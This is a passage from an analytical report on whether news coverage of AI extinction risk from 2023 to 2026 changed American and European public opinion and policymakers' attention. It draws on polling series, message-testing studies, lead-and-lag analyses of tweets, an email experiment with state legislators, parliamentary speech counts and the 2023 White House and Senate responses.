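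Some of the immediate effect is probably real, because Hoes and Gilardi also found an immediate effect when they compared readers of extinction headlines with a control group. As a share of the scale, the increase they found was around half of what the Observatory found for most of its items, although the questions differed.

The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets have more influence. More than 80 percent of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and TIME, compared with 55 and 62 percent for the two Fox items. But the groups were too small to rank the items with much confidence. The gap between 48 and 30 percent is 24 people versus 15, and the 95 percent margin of error on that difference is about 19 points. The items also differed in length, argument and choice of experts. Showing people the same article under different mastheads would better test the effect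 of trust.

Before seeing anything, 12.3 percent of participants in April 2023 named AI as a possible cause of extinction, up from 6.9 percent in an earlier round of the study in December 2022. Most still didn't name AI, a few weeks after the pause letter. The Observatory reports the increase as 178 percent, but the new figure is 178 percent of the old one, so the increase was 78 percent. The Observatory suggests that coverage of ChatGPT was responsible. That is plausible, but at least 80 percent of the April participants knew of ChatGPT, and some may have become uneasy by using it.

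### Which messages people find persuasive

A warning can worry people without making them act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which messages would make Americans sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes, which were jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They surveyed 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October 2025, asking each person 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and people picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly.

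Messages about jobs scored best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored worst overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Mental health also scored poorly, well below jobs and children, although the paper's abstract lists it among the everyday harms that raise public concern. One message was largely responsible: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was about zero, meaning people chose the remaining messages as best and as worst about equally often. The extinction theme had only three messages, so a single odd one could have distorted its score too.

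The method also gives only relative scores, so a message that loses to one about jobs might still persuade more people than no message. The researchers recorded what people said would move them rather than what they did. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but seldom connected them with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The jobs theme may therefore lead to fewer petitions than its score suggests.

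Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, and their co-authors come from a campaign agency and a think tank. They think extinction is a real danger and write that early warnings of it moved them to act. But a poor score for extinction supports the strategy they want campaigners to adopt, which is to build support for regulation by focusing on everyday harms, in the hope that the resulting laws will also reduce catastrophic risks.

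Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons for the low score: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers outside their own experience. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these reasons from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence that they apply to AI.

Their data on Google searches are more closely related to news coverage. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the 22-word statement came out, but from a very low base. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, after news reports about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose at the same time. So coverage can create interest in regulating AI, at least briefly, and coverage of Raine's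 death did so more than coverage of the statement, which hundreds of people had signed. However, people who search for a topic are curious about it but not necessarily worried.

### Questions that pollsters have repeated

Only a poll that repeats its question can show a change in opinion. Our World in Data points out that few surveys have tracked opinion on AI over a long period, and most measure it at a single point in time.

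The non-partisan Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the percentages who were more concerned by party, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
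|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 |

Nearly all of the increase came between the surveys of December 2022 and summer 2023, when AI coverage was multiplying, and it was almost the same in both parties. News coverage is a plausible cause, but ChatGPT also spread in those months. The question doesn't mention extinction or any other risk, and even in 2021 job loss was one of the main reasons people gave for concern. The series therefore can't show that warnings about superhuman AI contributed to the rise.

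After 2023 the national figure for concern hardly changed, but only because opposite shifts in the two parties offset each other. Concern rose from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Both groups had heard about the same letters and resignations. The most likely explanation is that people took cues from politicians, since President Trump favoured rapid development of AI, though Pew did not test this.

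Trends in concern also differed by age. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern among people over 30 rose mainly in the first two years of the series, while among younger adults it kept rising and reached 55 percent. The share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026. Pew surveyed 3,488 people in late June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face.

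The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". The table gives the share who were very or somewhat concerned.

| Date | People questioned | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March to April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

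The earliest figure, from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI…* (2023), dates from 3 April, a few days after the pause letter and Yudkowsky's article in TIME. Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement followed in May. Yet concern was slightly lower when YouGov asked again in November. If heavy coverage of extinction risk raised concern and kept it high, the November figure should have been higher than the April one.

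The first burst of coverage may already have had its effect by 3 April, since this series has no earlier reading. A British series goes back further. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial…* (2023) reports that the share of Britons who regarded AI as a top threat to human survival rose by 10 points that year, after six years of tracking. YouGov linked the rise to both ChatGPT and the extinction statement, and the poll can't separate their effects.

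The American figure of 36 percent for late 2024, reported by MarketingProfs, is too low to be sampling error. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* found that headlines about AI peaked in October 2024 and January 2025, so a shortage of AI news doesn't explain it. Perhaps fewer of the headlines were about extinction, or perhaps people had become less worried after using chatbots uneventfully for two years. Comparing the YouGov series with monthly counts of extinction stories would help decide between these explanations.

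YouGov found that concern rose again during 2025, and by its *AI* (2026) overall concern was back where it had started. The parties had probably diverged, though, as in Pew's data. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Three years of coverage seem to have made liberals more worried without much changing how worried conservatives were.

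### Polls after the September 2026 warnings

Within three weeks, Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 and the call for a slowdown that followed had led several pollsters to ask about extinction.

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Politico added these figures together and reported, in a passage that Common Dreams quotes, that 63 percent of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day".

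The total depends heavily on the word "moderate", which people might use for a 5 percent chance or a 30 percent chance. Without that answer, the total is 37 percent. If the 17 percent who chose "almost certainly" meant it literally, they were far more pessimistic than Hubinger, whose estimate was above 10 percent. Some may just have wanted to express strong dislike of AI.

Public First put the same questions to more than 2,000 people each in Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Between 55 and 65 percent of people in those countries and the United States saw at least a moderate risk, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Americans were not unusually frightened, even though the warnings came from American companies. The poll has no data from before the resignation, so it doesn't show whether the warnings frightened anyone who wasn't already worried.

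Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found even wider concern. In it, 73 percent of Americans were very concerned (38 percent) or somewhat concerned (35 percent) that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September comes closer to measuring a change, because it repeated a question from August. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 percent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August and the highest figure since the question was first asked in March. In the same poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. These figures don't show whether the news caused the rise.

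But the rise may not have happened. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. A change between two polls has a larger margin than either poll alone, because both can be wrong. The standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two results and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of respondents. With results of 0.39 and 0.36, and assuming that about 1,277 people took part in August too, this is 1.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of about 3.8 points. The true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7, so the data are consistent with no effect and also with a substantial one.

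In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from when it asked the same question in March. The Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's posts and Amodei's essay all came between the two polls.

Neither repeated question was about the future of humanity, though. A person can become much more afraid of what AI will do in 2030 and still find today's chatbots useful, so September's news could still have raised fear of extinction. YouGov's figures suggest that this fear did rise among liberals, but they compare September 2026 with 2023, so the increase could have come at any time in between.

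### Why results from different polls don't form a trend

YouGov found 45 percent of Americans concerned about extinction in spring 2026, and Quinnipiac found 73 percent in September. Most of the 28-point difference may come from the questions rather than a rise in concern. YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race, whereas Quinnipiac asked whether future systems "could potentially threaten" survival, which is much easier to agree with. YouGov also let people answer "not sure", and 18 percent did, while only 2 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion.

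Other pollsters asked how likely extinction was instead of how concerned people were. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

| Poll, all 2026 | What people were agreeing to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March to April | Concern that AI will end the human race | 45% |
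| Jain, May to June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico and Public First, September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten survival | 73% |

If the table showed a trend, fear of extinction would have fallen sharply in the spring and then nearly tripled over the summer.

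People who say they are "concerned" about AI causing human extinction may also mean different things. One person may think extinction is likely, while another thinks it very unlikely but terrible enough to worry about. Some of the concern may not be specific to AI. In a separate survey in early 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming one, and 41 percent were concerned, almost as many as for AI. Those respondents may have been thinking of AI or nuclear weapons, or they may distrust technology in general.

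Answers to questions about what to do depend just as much on wording. In Politico's poll, 48 percent of Americans favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31 percent favoured continuing. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, the option to pause included the statement that AI is good enough now, and the option to continue mentioned significant benefits. Someone satisfied with current AI could therefore have chosen the pause without fearing extinction.

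Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 percent of respondents chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47 percent chose to slow down. People who want a slowdown cannot say so when the only choices are pausing and continuing, so some of Politico's 48 percent probably wanted one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent thought slowing down would be a good thing and 13 percent a bad thing. None of these polls found more support for continuing at full speed than for some restraint.

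### Concern and priority

The polls about extinction measure whether people worry when a pollster raises the subject. Agenda-setting concerns how AI ranks against other issues, and it ranked low at least until the summer of 2026. In the survey that Jain reports, only 6 percent of voters put AI among their two most important issues, although 27 percent thought it likely to cause human extinction.

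Jain found that 25 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not rank it as a top issue. That leaves about 2 percent who thought extinction likely and did rank AI as a top issue, or roughly one in 13 of those who expected extinction. Allowing for rounding, voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a priority.

Prompted and unprompted answers show a similar gap. In April 2023, 46 percent of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race, while 12.3 percent of the Existential Risk Observatory's participants named AI without prompting. The samples are not equivalent, but the difference is too large for recruitment alone to explain.

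In its spring 2023 polling, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more Americans than AI did. When YouGov asked people in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to choose up to three likely causes of extinction, 55 percent picked nuclear war, 34 percent climate change and 26 percent a pandemic, all ahead of AI.

Extinction risk also competes with AI's other harms for public concern. In YouGov's survey of spring 2026, 18 percent of people were very concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 63 percent for misleading deepfakes, 57 percent for a decline in human oversight of decisions, 54 percent for the loss of privacy and 45 percent for the replacement of jobs. A decline in oversight is closer to what alignment researchers worry about than to most present harms, so people may care more about losing control of AI than the extinction question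 suggests.

Jain attributes the gap to voters treating a danger as theoretical until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares AI to abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that Americans did not want the Supreme Court to overturn Roe v. Wade, but not how strongly voters would react when it did. If he is right, the low priority voters gave AI in June 2026 is a poor guide to how they would react to a serious accident.

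Another explanation is that many people who tell a pollster that extinction is likely don't really believe it. Their answer has no consequences for them, and someone who expected to die because of AI would presumably rank it above petrol prices. Others may believe it but think that no politician can do anything about it, or expect it to happen long after the next election. Answers to the question about top issues don't show how many people fall into each group.

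YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious in Economist/YouGov polling from 18 to 21 September. But people can call a risk very serious without putting it ahead of other concerns, so repeating Jain's question would better test whether the break-in and the warnings made AI a priority. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose at the end of September, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm on their own, so the break-in and the warnings had not made autonomous AI the public's main fear about the technology.

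## Whether news and public opinion lead policymakers: statistics and experiments

A reporter asked the White House about Yudkowsky's article within a day of its publication, so news about AI risk can reach officials. It is harder to show that news or public concern makes officials pay more attention to AI, because journalists, the public and officials may all be reacting to the same new models.

A few researchers have tested whether news and public opinion influence policymakers. Some check whose attention rises first, and others randomly assign politicians to receive different messages. The main tests on AI predate ChatGPT, and none concerns extinction.

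### Tweets from the public and Congress

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) is the most thorough attempt to find out whether the public, members of Congress or the news media lead the others on AI. Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, compared what the three groups wrote about AI each week from January 2017 to December 2019, so the data end almost three years before ChatGPT's release.

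For the public, he collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI. For policymakers, he searched about 1.1 million tweets by members of Congress for terms such as "machine learning", "facial recognition" and "deepfake", and found 1,477 about AI. Fewer than half of the members had posted any. For the media, he used 5,773 New York Times articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence".

People who tweet with the hashtag #AI are not representative of the public. Twitter users were younger, more educated and more urban than other Americans, and many of those who used the hashtag probably worked with AI. Schiff argues that they resemble the people who contact their representatives and attend hearings, so politicians have reason to notice them.

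Schiff also counted how many texts used each of three frames. The innovation frame presents AI as a source of economic growth, the ethics frame stresses its social and moral effects, and the competition frame presents it as a contest with countries such as China. He listed keywords for each frame and counted a text under every frame whose keywords it contained. The keywords included "invest" and "productivity" for innovation, "bias" and "privacy" for ethics, and "arms race" for competition.

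The ethics list also included "safe", "threat", "humanity" and "human control", so a tweet warning that AI might escape human control would have counted as ethics, as would a tweet about biased hiring software. The study has no separate category for existential risk. Schiff notes that an "AI safety" frame, which draws on both ethics and existential risk, became more prominent in the 2020s.

The keywords worked fairly well on tweets, which Schiff checked by reading 1,000 from the public and 1,000 from Congress. They were worse at distinguishing newspaper articles, because a long article is likely to contain a word such as "change" or "potential" whatever it is about. About 90 percent of the Times articles counted as innovation.

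### How a lead-and-lag test works

A lead-and-lag test checks whether one group's attention predicts another group's attention later, for example whether officials talk more about AI after the public does. The test has to account for how much officials were already talking about AI, because attention tends to persist, and if both groups talk more about AI every year, each will seem to follow the other.

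Suppose a parliament mentions AI ten times in an average week. Interest fades gradually, so a week with 16 mentions is usually followed by one with about 13. A researcher takes all the weeks that followed a 16-mention week and groups them by how much the public discussed AI the week before. If officials average 15 mentions after weeks of heavy public discussion and 11 after quiet ones, public attention helps predict official attention the following week. If they average 13 in both groups, public attention adds nothing to a prediction based on officials' past mentions alone.

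The invented figures fit this equation:

officials this week = 5 + 0.5 × officials last week + 2 × public last week

Here public attention is +1 in a busy week and −1 in a quiet week. The test is whether the last number, 2, is distinguishable from zero.

Vector autoregression jointly estimates one such equation for each group, and every equation includes the past attention of all the groups. It can therefore also test whether officials lead the public, or whether newspapers lead both. Schiff used it with three groups and two weeks of past attention.

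### What Schiff found

Schiff also ran a simpler analysis that compared two groups at a time within the same week. The table shows how much one group's messages rose, relative to their usual weekly number, when another group's messages rose by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks P values below 0.05.

| Rise in one group's attention, and the group compared | All AI messages | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
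|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, Congress | +22.4%* | +20.2%* | +13.1% | +3.7% |
| New York Times, Congress | +13.1%* | +18.0%* | +13.6% | +3.7% |
| Congress, New York Times | +8.5%* | +9.0%* | +6.1% | +1.2% |
| Congress, public | +2.4%* | +1.7%* | +2.8% | +1.4% |
| Public, New York Times | +0.9% | +6.7% | +3.3% | −2.0% |
| New York Times, public | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.9% | −0.9% |

The link from the public to Congress was the largest, at about one and a half extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress. The percentage increase may be somewhat too high, because it is based on Schiff's usual weekly figure of 6.66 tweets for Congress, while 1,477 tweets over three years is more than nine a week. With the larger figure, the increase would be about 16 percent.

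Vector autoregression gave a similar ranking. Public attention accounted for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, and the New York Times for 4 to 5 percent, though the estimate for the Times was too uncertain to rule out no influence. Congress had no detectable influence on the public.

Schiff concludes that public discussion of AI leads policymakers' attention in general and when it concerns innovation, but not when it concerns ethics. This contradicts the common expectation that the public would be the voice of ethical concern. It also differs from a 2019 study by Barberá and colleagues of 100 policy topics, which found that the general public did not lead Congress, although more attentive groups had a modest influence.

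The result for ethics is less clear than that conclusion suggests. The estimated increase was 13.1 percent, but Congress posted so few tweets about ethics that chance could easily have produced it. The keywords also missed about 30 percent of the public's tweets about ethics, which would make a real link harder to detect. The study therefore does not rule out an influence on ethical questions.

The long-term trend is better evidence that Congress was not following the public on ethics. The share of Congress's AI tweets that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half in three years. Among the public, the share rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Something else must have drawn Congress's attention to ethics, and academics and campaign groups are likely candidates. The share of Times articles that mentioned ethics also rose, from around 70 percent to more than 90 percent.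 Schiff had concluded in his earlier dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), that experts were the main influence on the US AI agenda and that the public did not appear to shape concrete policies.

### Why prediction is not proof of cause

Public attention to AI could rise before official attention without influencing it. If a company releases a striking new model, enthusiasts might post about it that evening, while a senator's staff take a week to prepare a statement. The posts would predict the statement even if nobody in the senator's office had read them.

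Policymakers can even appear to follow public attention that they caused. For example, if a committee announces a hearing on AI, people may discuss it for a week before the members post anything.

Schiff warns against treating his results as proof of causation, but he argues that a shared outside cause is less likely because the influence seemed to run mostly from the public to Congress. The percentages exaggerate the difference between the two directions, though, because a few extra tweets are a large share of Congress's weekly total and a tiny share of the public's 31,000. The statistical evidence for the two links was about equally strong, with P values of 0.003 from the public to Congress and 0.002 from Congress to the public.

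Timing is a bigger problem, because most of the association appeared within the same week. When Schiff used only public attention from one, two or three weeks earlier, the effects were smaller and no longer statistically significant. Politicians on Twitter may well respond within days, but weekly totals cannot show who posted first. Vector autoregression only partly solves this, because estimates like Schiff's depend on an assumption about which group moves first when several move in the same week.

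The study is therefore good evidence that Congress and the public paid attention to AI at the same times, and weaker evidence that the public led Congress. A lead-and-lag test for spring 2023 would be even harder because it would have to separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### Stories sent to state legislators

An experiment avoids these problems because the researcher decides who receives which message. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, nearly all of them. They randomly assigned each office one of six versions of the email (Schiff and Schiff 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*). Two versions told a story, two offered expert information, and two served as controls that only described the think tank. In each pair, one version framed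 AI in terms of ethics and the other in terms of competition.

Schiff and Schiff's later account, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), gives examples of the stories. One was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error, and another was about growing competition between the United States and China. Every email also invited the legislator to a webinar on AI that December.

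Schiff and Schiff measured whether anyone in a legislator's office clicked a link, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control email, expert information increased this engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent. The difference between the two was too small to show that stories work better. Ethical and competitive framings were equally effective, whichever party the legislator belonged to.

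These increases are relative, so they can sound larger than they are. If 3 in 100 offices responded to the control email, a 34 percent increase would mean about 4 in 100. The control email was also a weak comparison, since a link to an organisation's website is less inviting than a story or a fact sheet.

Offices in states with less experience of AI policy responded more, which suggests that outside groups have most influence when an issue is new. Offices in states with well-staffed, professional legislatures also responded more. This makes it harder to inform the legislatures that know least, because many of them have few staff to read the emails.

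Opening an email shows that its sender or subject line attracted someone's attention for a moment. Clicking a link shows a little more interest, and attending a webinar shows much more. None of these shows that the legislator believed the message, remembered it a month later or voted differently because of it. The person who clicked may have been an assistant, and a legislator who opposes regulation may click to learn what its supporters are planning.

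The emails also came from a think tank, so the experiment did not test the effect of news. It does make one step between coverage and policy more plausible. If an email about one person's arrest holds a legislator's attention as well as a fact sheet does, a newspaper article about that arrest might too. But neither example resembles a prediction of extinction. Williams's arrest had already happened and had an obvious remedy.

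*Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?*, by Senninger and Seeberg, reports a Danish experiment, not about AI, that compared politicians' interest in public concern about a problem, rival parties' attention to it, news stories, and statistics. According to the summary *Why Politicians Click*, the researchers emailed more than 6,000 political candidates an invitation to view a report and randomly varied its contents. Statistics and public opinion attracted the most interest. News may matter less to politicians than people often assume, or the candidates may have already seen the news and wanted something new.

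American state legislators seem to respond to news in their own regions. *Bottom Up?* used more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021 to study how state lawmakers' attention changes, and found that they responded to local concerns and regional media as well as national debates. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from CSMaP, the New York University research centre behind the study, adds that politically engaged partisans had a stronger influence. If the same is true of AI, a few committed campaigners may affect lawmakers more than many mildly worried voters. That would help explain how an issue could advance even though only 6 percent of voters ranked it among their top two.

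### Who wrote Sweden's opinion pieces

Newspapers also publish policymakers' own arguments, so researchers can check whether politicians or other people wrote more of the arguments about AI. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for Sweden in *Setting the AI Agenda*. They searched the debate and opinion sections of leading newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 articles that mentioned AI, but only 74 that were about it. Three Swedish-speaking researchers read these 74 and noted whether the main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. Long-term risks included hypothetical dangers and threats to humanity's existence.

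Academics wrote 31 of the articles, people in industry 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organisations 10. Academics and people in industry co-wrote the other four. Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite led the debate. They contrast this with earlier research showing that Swedish voters in the 1980s and 1990s tended to follow the parties' opinions on computers and robots.

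After ChatGPT's release, the number of articles rose sharply. Articles about short-term risks increased most, with a smaller rise in those about long-term risks. Over the whole period, 31 articles were about short-term risks and 11 about long-term ones. No politician or non-governmental organisation wrote any of the 11, and one mathematician wrote four. Most of the computer scientists in the sample wrote about short-term risk, but none wrote about long-term risk.

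One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had co-written two of the 74 articles, including one whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Her colleagues coded both, and she disclosed this. The published table also has small errors, such as classifying only 12 of the politicians' 14 articles. Neither point affects the main finding that academics wrote more than politicians did.

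The word "led" is a larger problem, because the study counts who wrote opinion pieces and doesn't test whether anyone acted on them. Swedish politicians might have read the academics' articles and changed their priorities, or ignored them. Politicians can also make their case in parliament or on television, and they may have written little because the European Union was already preparing rules on AI. The study does show that Swedish politicians were not repeating warnings of extinction in the opinion pages in the months when such warnings were most prominent abroad.

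### How often legislatures mention AI

Legislators have talked about AI much more since 2022, though the increase began earlier. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* reports that mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose 21.3 percent, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024. The 2024 total was more than nine times the 2016 total. *How New Issues Become Polarized* reports that American states considered more than 150 pieces of legislation on AI and algorithms between 2019 and 2022, the years leading up to ChatGPT.

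In the largest recent study, *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for terms related to AI and automation in many languages, then used a language model to identify speeches about AI's effects on work. The model's labels matched a human coder's on 97.8 percent of the speeches both checked.

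The share of parliamentary speeches that mentioned AI or related technology rose from 1.06 percent in 2023 to 1.70 percent in the first four months of 2026. The share of those speeches that were about work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Speeches about AI and work therefore grew from about 0.19 to 0.57 percent of all speeches, which accounts for roughly 60 percent of the total growth in speeches about AI. Speeches about other aspects of AI grew from about 0.87 to 1.13 percent of all speeches. Nobody has counted how many of these were about extinction, but even if many were, the subject would have taken up very little of parliaments' time.

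Politicians' growing interest in jobs matches public concern, since Americans found messages about jobs more compelling than messages about extinction. But the match doesn't show who influenced whom. Politicians have long talked about jobs, and AI companies were selling workplace tools, which could also explain the interest.

Party families differed little in how often they discussed AI and work but greatly in what they said. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view presented AI as a threat to workers. Among conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties, 80 to 86 percent of such speeches presented it as an opportunity. Some speeches presented it as both. Governing parties were more optimistic than opposition parties. News coverage may have helped put AI on parliaments' agendas, but it did not determine what parties thought should be done about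 it. Across all parties, more than half of the proposed responses were to encourage AI and invest in it, and about a fifth were to regulate or restrict it.

Officials can also learn about AI directly from witnesses at hearings, so a senator who repeats a warning that appeared in newspapers may have heard it first from the head of an AI company. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 102 AI-related witnesses at US congressional hearings in 2025, compared with 5 in 2017. Of the 2025 witnesses, 37 percent came from industry, the largest share of any group, and 15 percent came from academia. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that participants in a series of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024 came overwhelmingly from the technology industry.

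### The missing test for existential risk

No published study appears to have tested whether coverage of existential risk makes policymakers pay more attention to it. Schiff's data predate the surge in such coverage and group existential risk with other ethical concerns. The stories sent to state legislators were about an arrest and an international rivalry. The Swedish researchers counted authors, and Chueri and Törnberg coded speeches about work.

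The parliamentary speeches could provide a test. They cover the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement, though they end before the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation. Researchers could compare speeches that mention extinction or loss of control, day by day, with news stories on the same subject. They would need to allow for the release dates of new models and for previously scheduled hearings.

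Repeating the email experiment would be simpler. Researchers could send some legislators a news story about extinction, others a story about fraud or bias, and the rest a plain invitation. They could also track the legislators' bill sponsorship and votes, which are public, over the following year. One email would probably have too small an effect to detect in votes, but the clicks would at least show whether legislators' offices pay as much attention to stories about extinction as to stories about fraud or bias.

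## From headlines to government action, 2023 to 2026

Until someone runs such tests, the best evidence on whether coverage of existential risk influences governments is the record of particular decisions. Officials sometimes say what prompted a decision, and earlier documents can show whether they had already started work on it. Neither kind of evidence is conclusive, because a minister may cite a news story to justify an existing plan, or act on a story without admitting it.

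### The White House in spring 2023

In March 2023, a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the pause letter and Yudkowsky's article. According to the White House transcript, she used the phrase "comprehensive process" five times and pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the administration had published in October 2022. The blueprint covers matters such as discrimination, privacy and the right to an explanation of an automated decision, but it does not address the risk that Yudkowsky had described.

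Jean-Pierre announced nothing, and the most visible result of the exchange was more news coverage. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* reported the questions its own correspondent, Peter Doocy, had asked, and included Yudkowsky's qualification, which Doocy had left out at the briefing.

AI did become a higher priority inside the White House in spring 2023. *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, Diamond's June 2023 report for CNN, describes a meeting in early April at which President Biden watched ChatGPT turn a Supreme Court ruling into a Bruce Springsteen song. Senior officials were soon meeting about AI two or three times a week. Diamond attributes the change to the surge of interest in ChatGPT. Several people familiar with the work also credited Jeff Zients, who had a background in technology and had become chief of staff in February. Diamond quotes the extinction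 statement as part of the build-up to the April meeting, but it came out about eight weeks after the meeting.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy at the White House until summer 2022, told Diamond that ChatGPT had served to "democratize the fear". Specialists already had these concerns, he said, but Congress and the White House greatly stepped up their work on AI once the general public shared them. His account supports the view that public concern led to official action. But that concern began with a product that anyone could try, including the president, and news coverage was only one way people heard about it.

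On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. The New York Times had reported Hinton's departure from Google three days earlier, but the meeting, which nine other senior officials attended, probably took longer than that to arrange. The White House (2023) summary lists risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, and does not mention extinction. Harris (2023), in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, gave a similar list and recalled protecting elderly people from online scammers when she was California's attorney general.

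In July 2023, seven companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would test their models before release and develop ways to mark AI-generated content.

### The Senate hearing

Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, said that "a year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing" because the technology had not yet come to public attention. His remark is unusually direct evidence that public attention put AI on a committee's agenda, though he was referring to awareness of the technology rather than of the warnings.

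The U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, also contains explanations other than news coverage. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, said Congress had failed to act on social media in time and should not repeat the mistake. He opened the hearing by playing a recording of words written by ChatGPT, spoken in a clone of his voice made by software trained on his speeches. Like Biden, he had seen what AI could do firsthand rather than through the news.

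In his opening remarks at the hearing, Blumenthal listed disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women, fraud and deepfakes, and called the loss of jobs perhaps his biggest nightmare. Hawley asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb, but his first questions were about companies and foreign governments using it to influence voters. If coverage of the pause letter had set the hearing's agenda, loss of control would probably have been prominent in the opening remarks.

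Blumenthal raised extinction by reading out Altman's 2015 line about the threat from superhuman machine intelligence, but he misread the line and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered at length about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, then pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman replied that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" in many ways, but did not describe any of them. He signed the extinction statement two weeks later.

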